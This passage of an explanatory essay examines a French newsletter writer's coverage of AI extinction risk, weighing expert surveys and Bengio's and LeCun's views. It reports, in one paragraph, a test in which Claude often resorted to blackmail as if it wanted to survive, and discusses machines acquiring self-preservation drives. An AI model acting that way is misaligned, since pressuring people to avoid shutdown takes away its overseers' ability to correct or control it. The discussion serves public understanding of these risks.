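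The median was higher for extinction through loss of control than for extinction from AI in general, although the first is one case of the second and so can't be more probable. Different people answered the two questions, and the groups were small, but AI Impacts found the same pattern in late 2023 with 2,778 respondents and a response rate of about 15%. The medians were again 10% when the question mentioned control and 5% when it didn't. Depending on the wording, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, so "half" is accurate for the wording that drew the most worried answers. Mentioning control seems to have led people to picture a particular disaster, which suggests that many didn't have a settled estimate.

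Jestin had been more careful in April 2023, when he quoted a passage that included permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, though it cited "over 700" researchers when only 162 had answered the question. By 2025 the claim mentioned only extinction. That makes it more alarming than the survey supports, since some respondents may have been thinking of a world where people survive but no longer decide anything.

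Expert worry of this kind is good evidence that extinction is not just a fantasy of people who don't understand the technology. It is much weaker evidence for any particular probability, because the people surveyed know how to build AI, not how a society full of it will turn out. The field also attracts people who believe in the danger. In April 2023 Jestin quoted a *New York Times* passage saying that Yudkowsky's writings had helped inspire the founding of OpenAI and DeepMind, and that people convinced of the danger had gone to work in the leading labs. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, outside forecasters with strong records put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, compared with 3% among AI experts. But those forecasters also thought it very unlikely that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by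 2025, which it did, so their low estimate deserves some suspicion too.

Bengio's position has become more complicated since the episode. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he had gone from feeling "desperate" to being more optimistic, as his non-profit LawZero appointed a board to guide its work on safer AI. In February, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) and more than a hundred other experts reviewed the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports his warning that machines with "preservation goals" of their own could cause human extinction within ten years. In an interview with the World Economic Forum, he said that risks that feel like science fiction might come much faster than people anticipate. His optimism is compatible with these warnings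 because he thinks a technical fix is possible, but it still has to be built.

### LeCun's objection to AGI

In late 2025 Jestin released an eight-minute episode on why LeCun thinks AGI is "un concept bidon", a bogus concept. *Tout brûler jusqu'à la Manche ?* lists the episode without a description, but LeCun has often made the argument elsewhere. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he calls the term a misnomer because human intelligence is "quite specialized", and says his team at Meta preferred "advanced machine intelligence". On a webcast quoted in Briefly's *Is 'artificial general intelligence' an illusion?*, he says that many animals beat people at some tasks, and that people believe their intelligence is general only because they can't think of problems beyond their grasp.

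Hassabis replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that no mind is best at everything, but that a human brain can in principle learn almost anything computable, given enough time and memory. LeCun answered that he objected to using "general" to mean "human-level", so much of their disagreement is about terminology.

In the 2023 radio interview that Jestin summarised, LeCun said it was "obvious" that AI would eventually surpass human intelligence at every level. He didn't think people should fear this, because he expected such systems to amplify human intelligence. According to TechSpot, he has called the idea of extinction "complete B.S."

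LeCun has two main reasons, neither of which depends on the word AGI. The first is that today's language models won't get there. "AI sucks," he told an audience at Brown University (2026) in April, arguing that these systems manipulate language well but are helpless in the physical world. He wants to build systems with "world models", which would let them predict the results of an action before taking it. If he's right, the danger is further off. But the issue in which Jestin relayed LeCun's view that language models are a "dead end" also reports that they had begun solving high-level mathematical problems, which is some evidence against that view.

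LeCun's other reason is that machines will have no drive to survive or dominate unless somebody builds it in. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that people have these drives because of evolution. Yudkowsky would answer that a system needs no survival instinct, since almost any goal gives it a reason to stay switched on. The blackmail test that Jestin reported in 2025 is some evidence against LeCun, because Claude often behaved as if it wanted to survive, though nobody had set out to give it that wish. Anthropic later said that the model had picked this up from stories about evil AI. If that is right, models can acquire drives without anyone intending it, but developers may also be able to train the behaviour out.

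### Jestin's own position

Jestin gives no probability of extinction in the newsletters and episode descriptions discussed here, and he has not called for a pause, a treaty or a law. The nearest he comes to a verdict is "un risque existentiel non négligeable" ("a non-negligible existential risk"), in a title that puts the phrase in quotation marks and attributes it to the three researchers ("nous disent", "they tell us"). In French, as in English, the phrase can mean anything from barely worth mentioning to very serious.

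Jestin calls the three points "quick reminders", treating them as things readers should already know, and offers no counterargument. By contrast, he presents the views of Yudkowsky and LeCun as theirs. When he speaks for himself about AI, he is more often amazed than afraid. In March 2023, after describing how a business professor had used AI to produce a marketing campaign in half an hour, he wrote, "On change vraiment d'ère, et ce n'est que le début" ("We really are entering a new era, and this is only the beginning").

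There is no sign that he changed his mind either, though he stopped promoting the June 2025 episode fairly soon. In December 2025 his list of recent podcasts included the LeCun episode and an older one on the decline of human intelligence, but not the one on extinction. By February 2026 he had added one on whether the AI bubble would burst. In July the list was down to three episodes, none of them about AI. He had also dropped the Zubrin interview on Mars, so the lists may only reflect what he felt like recommending that week.
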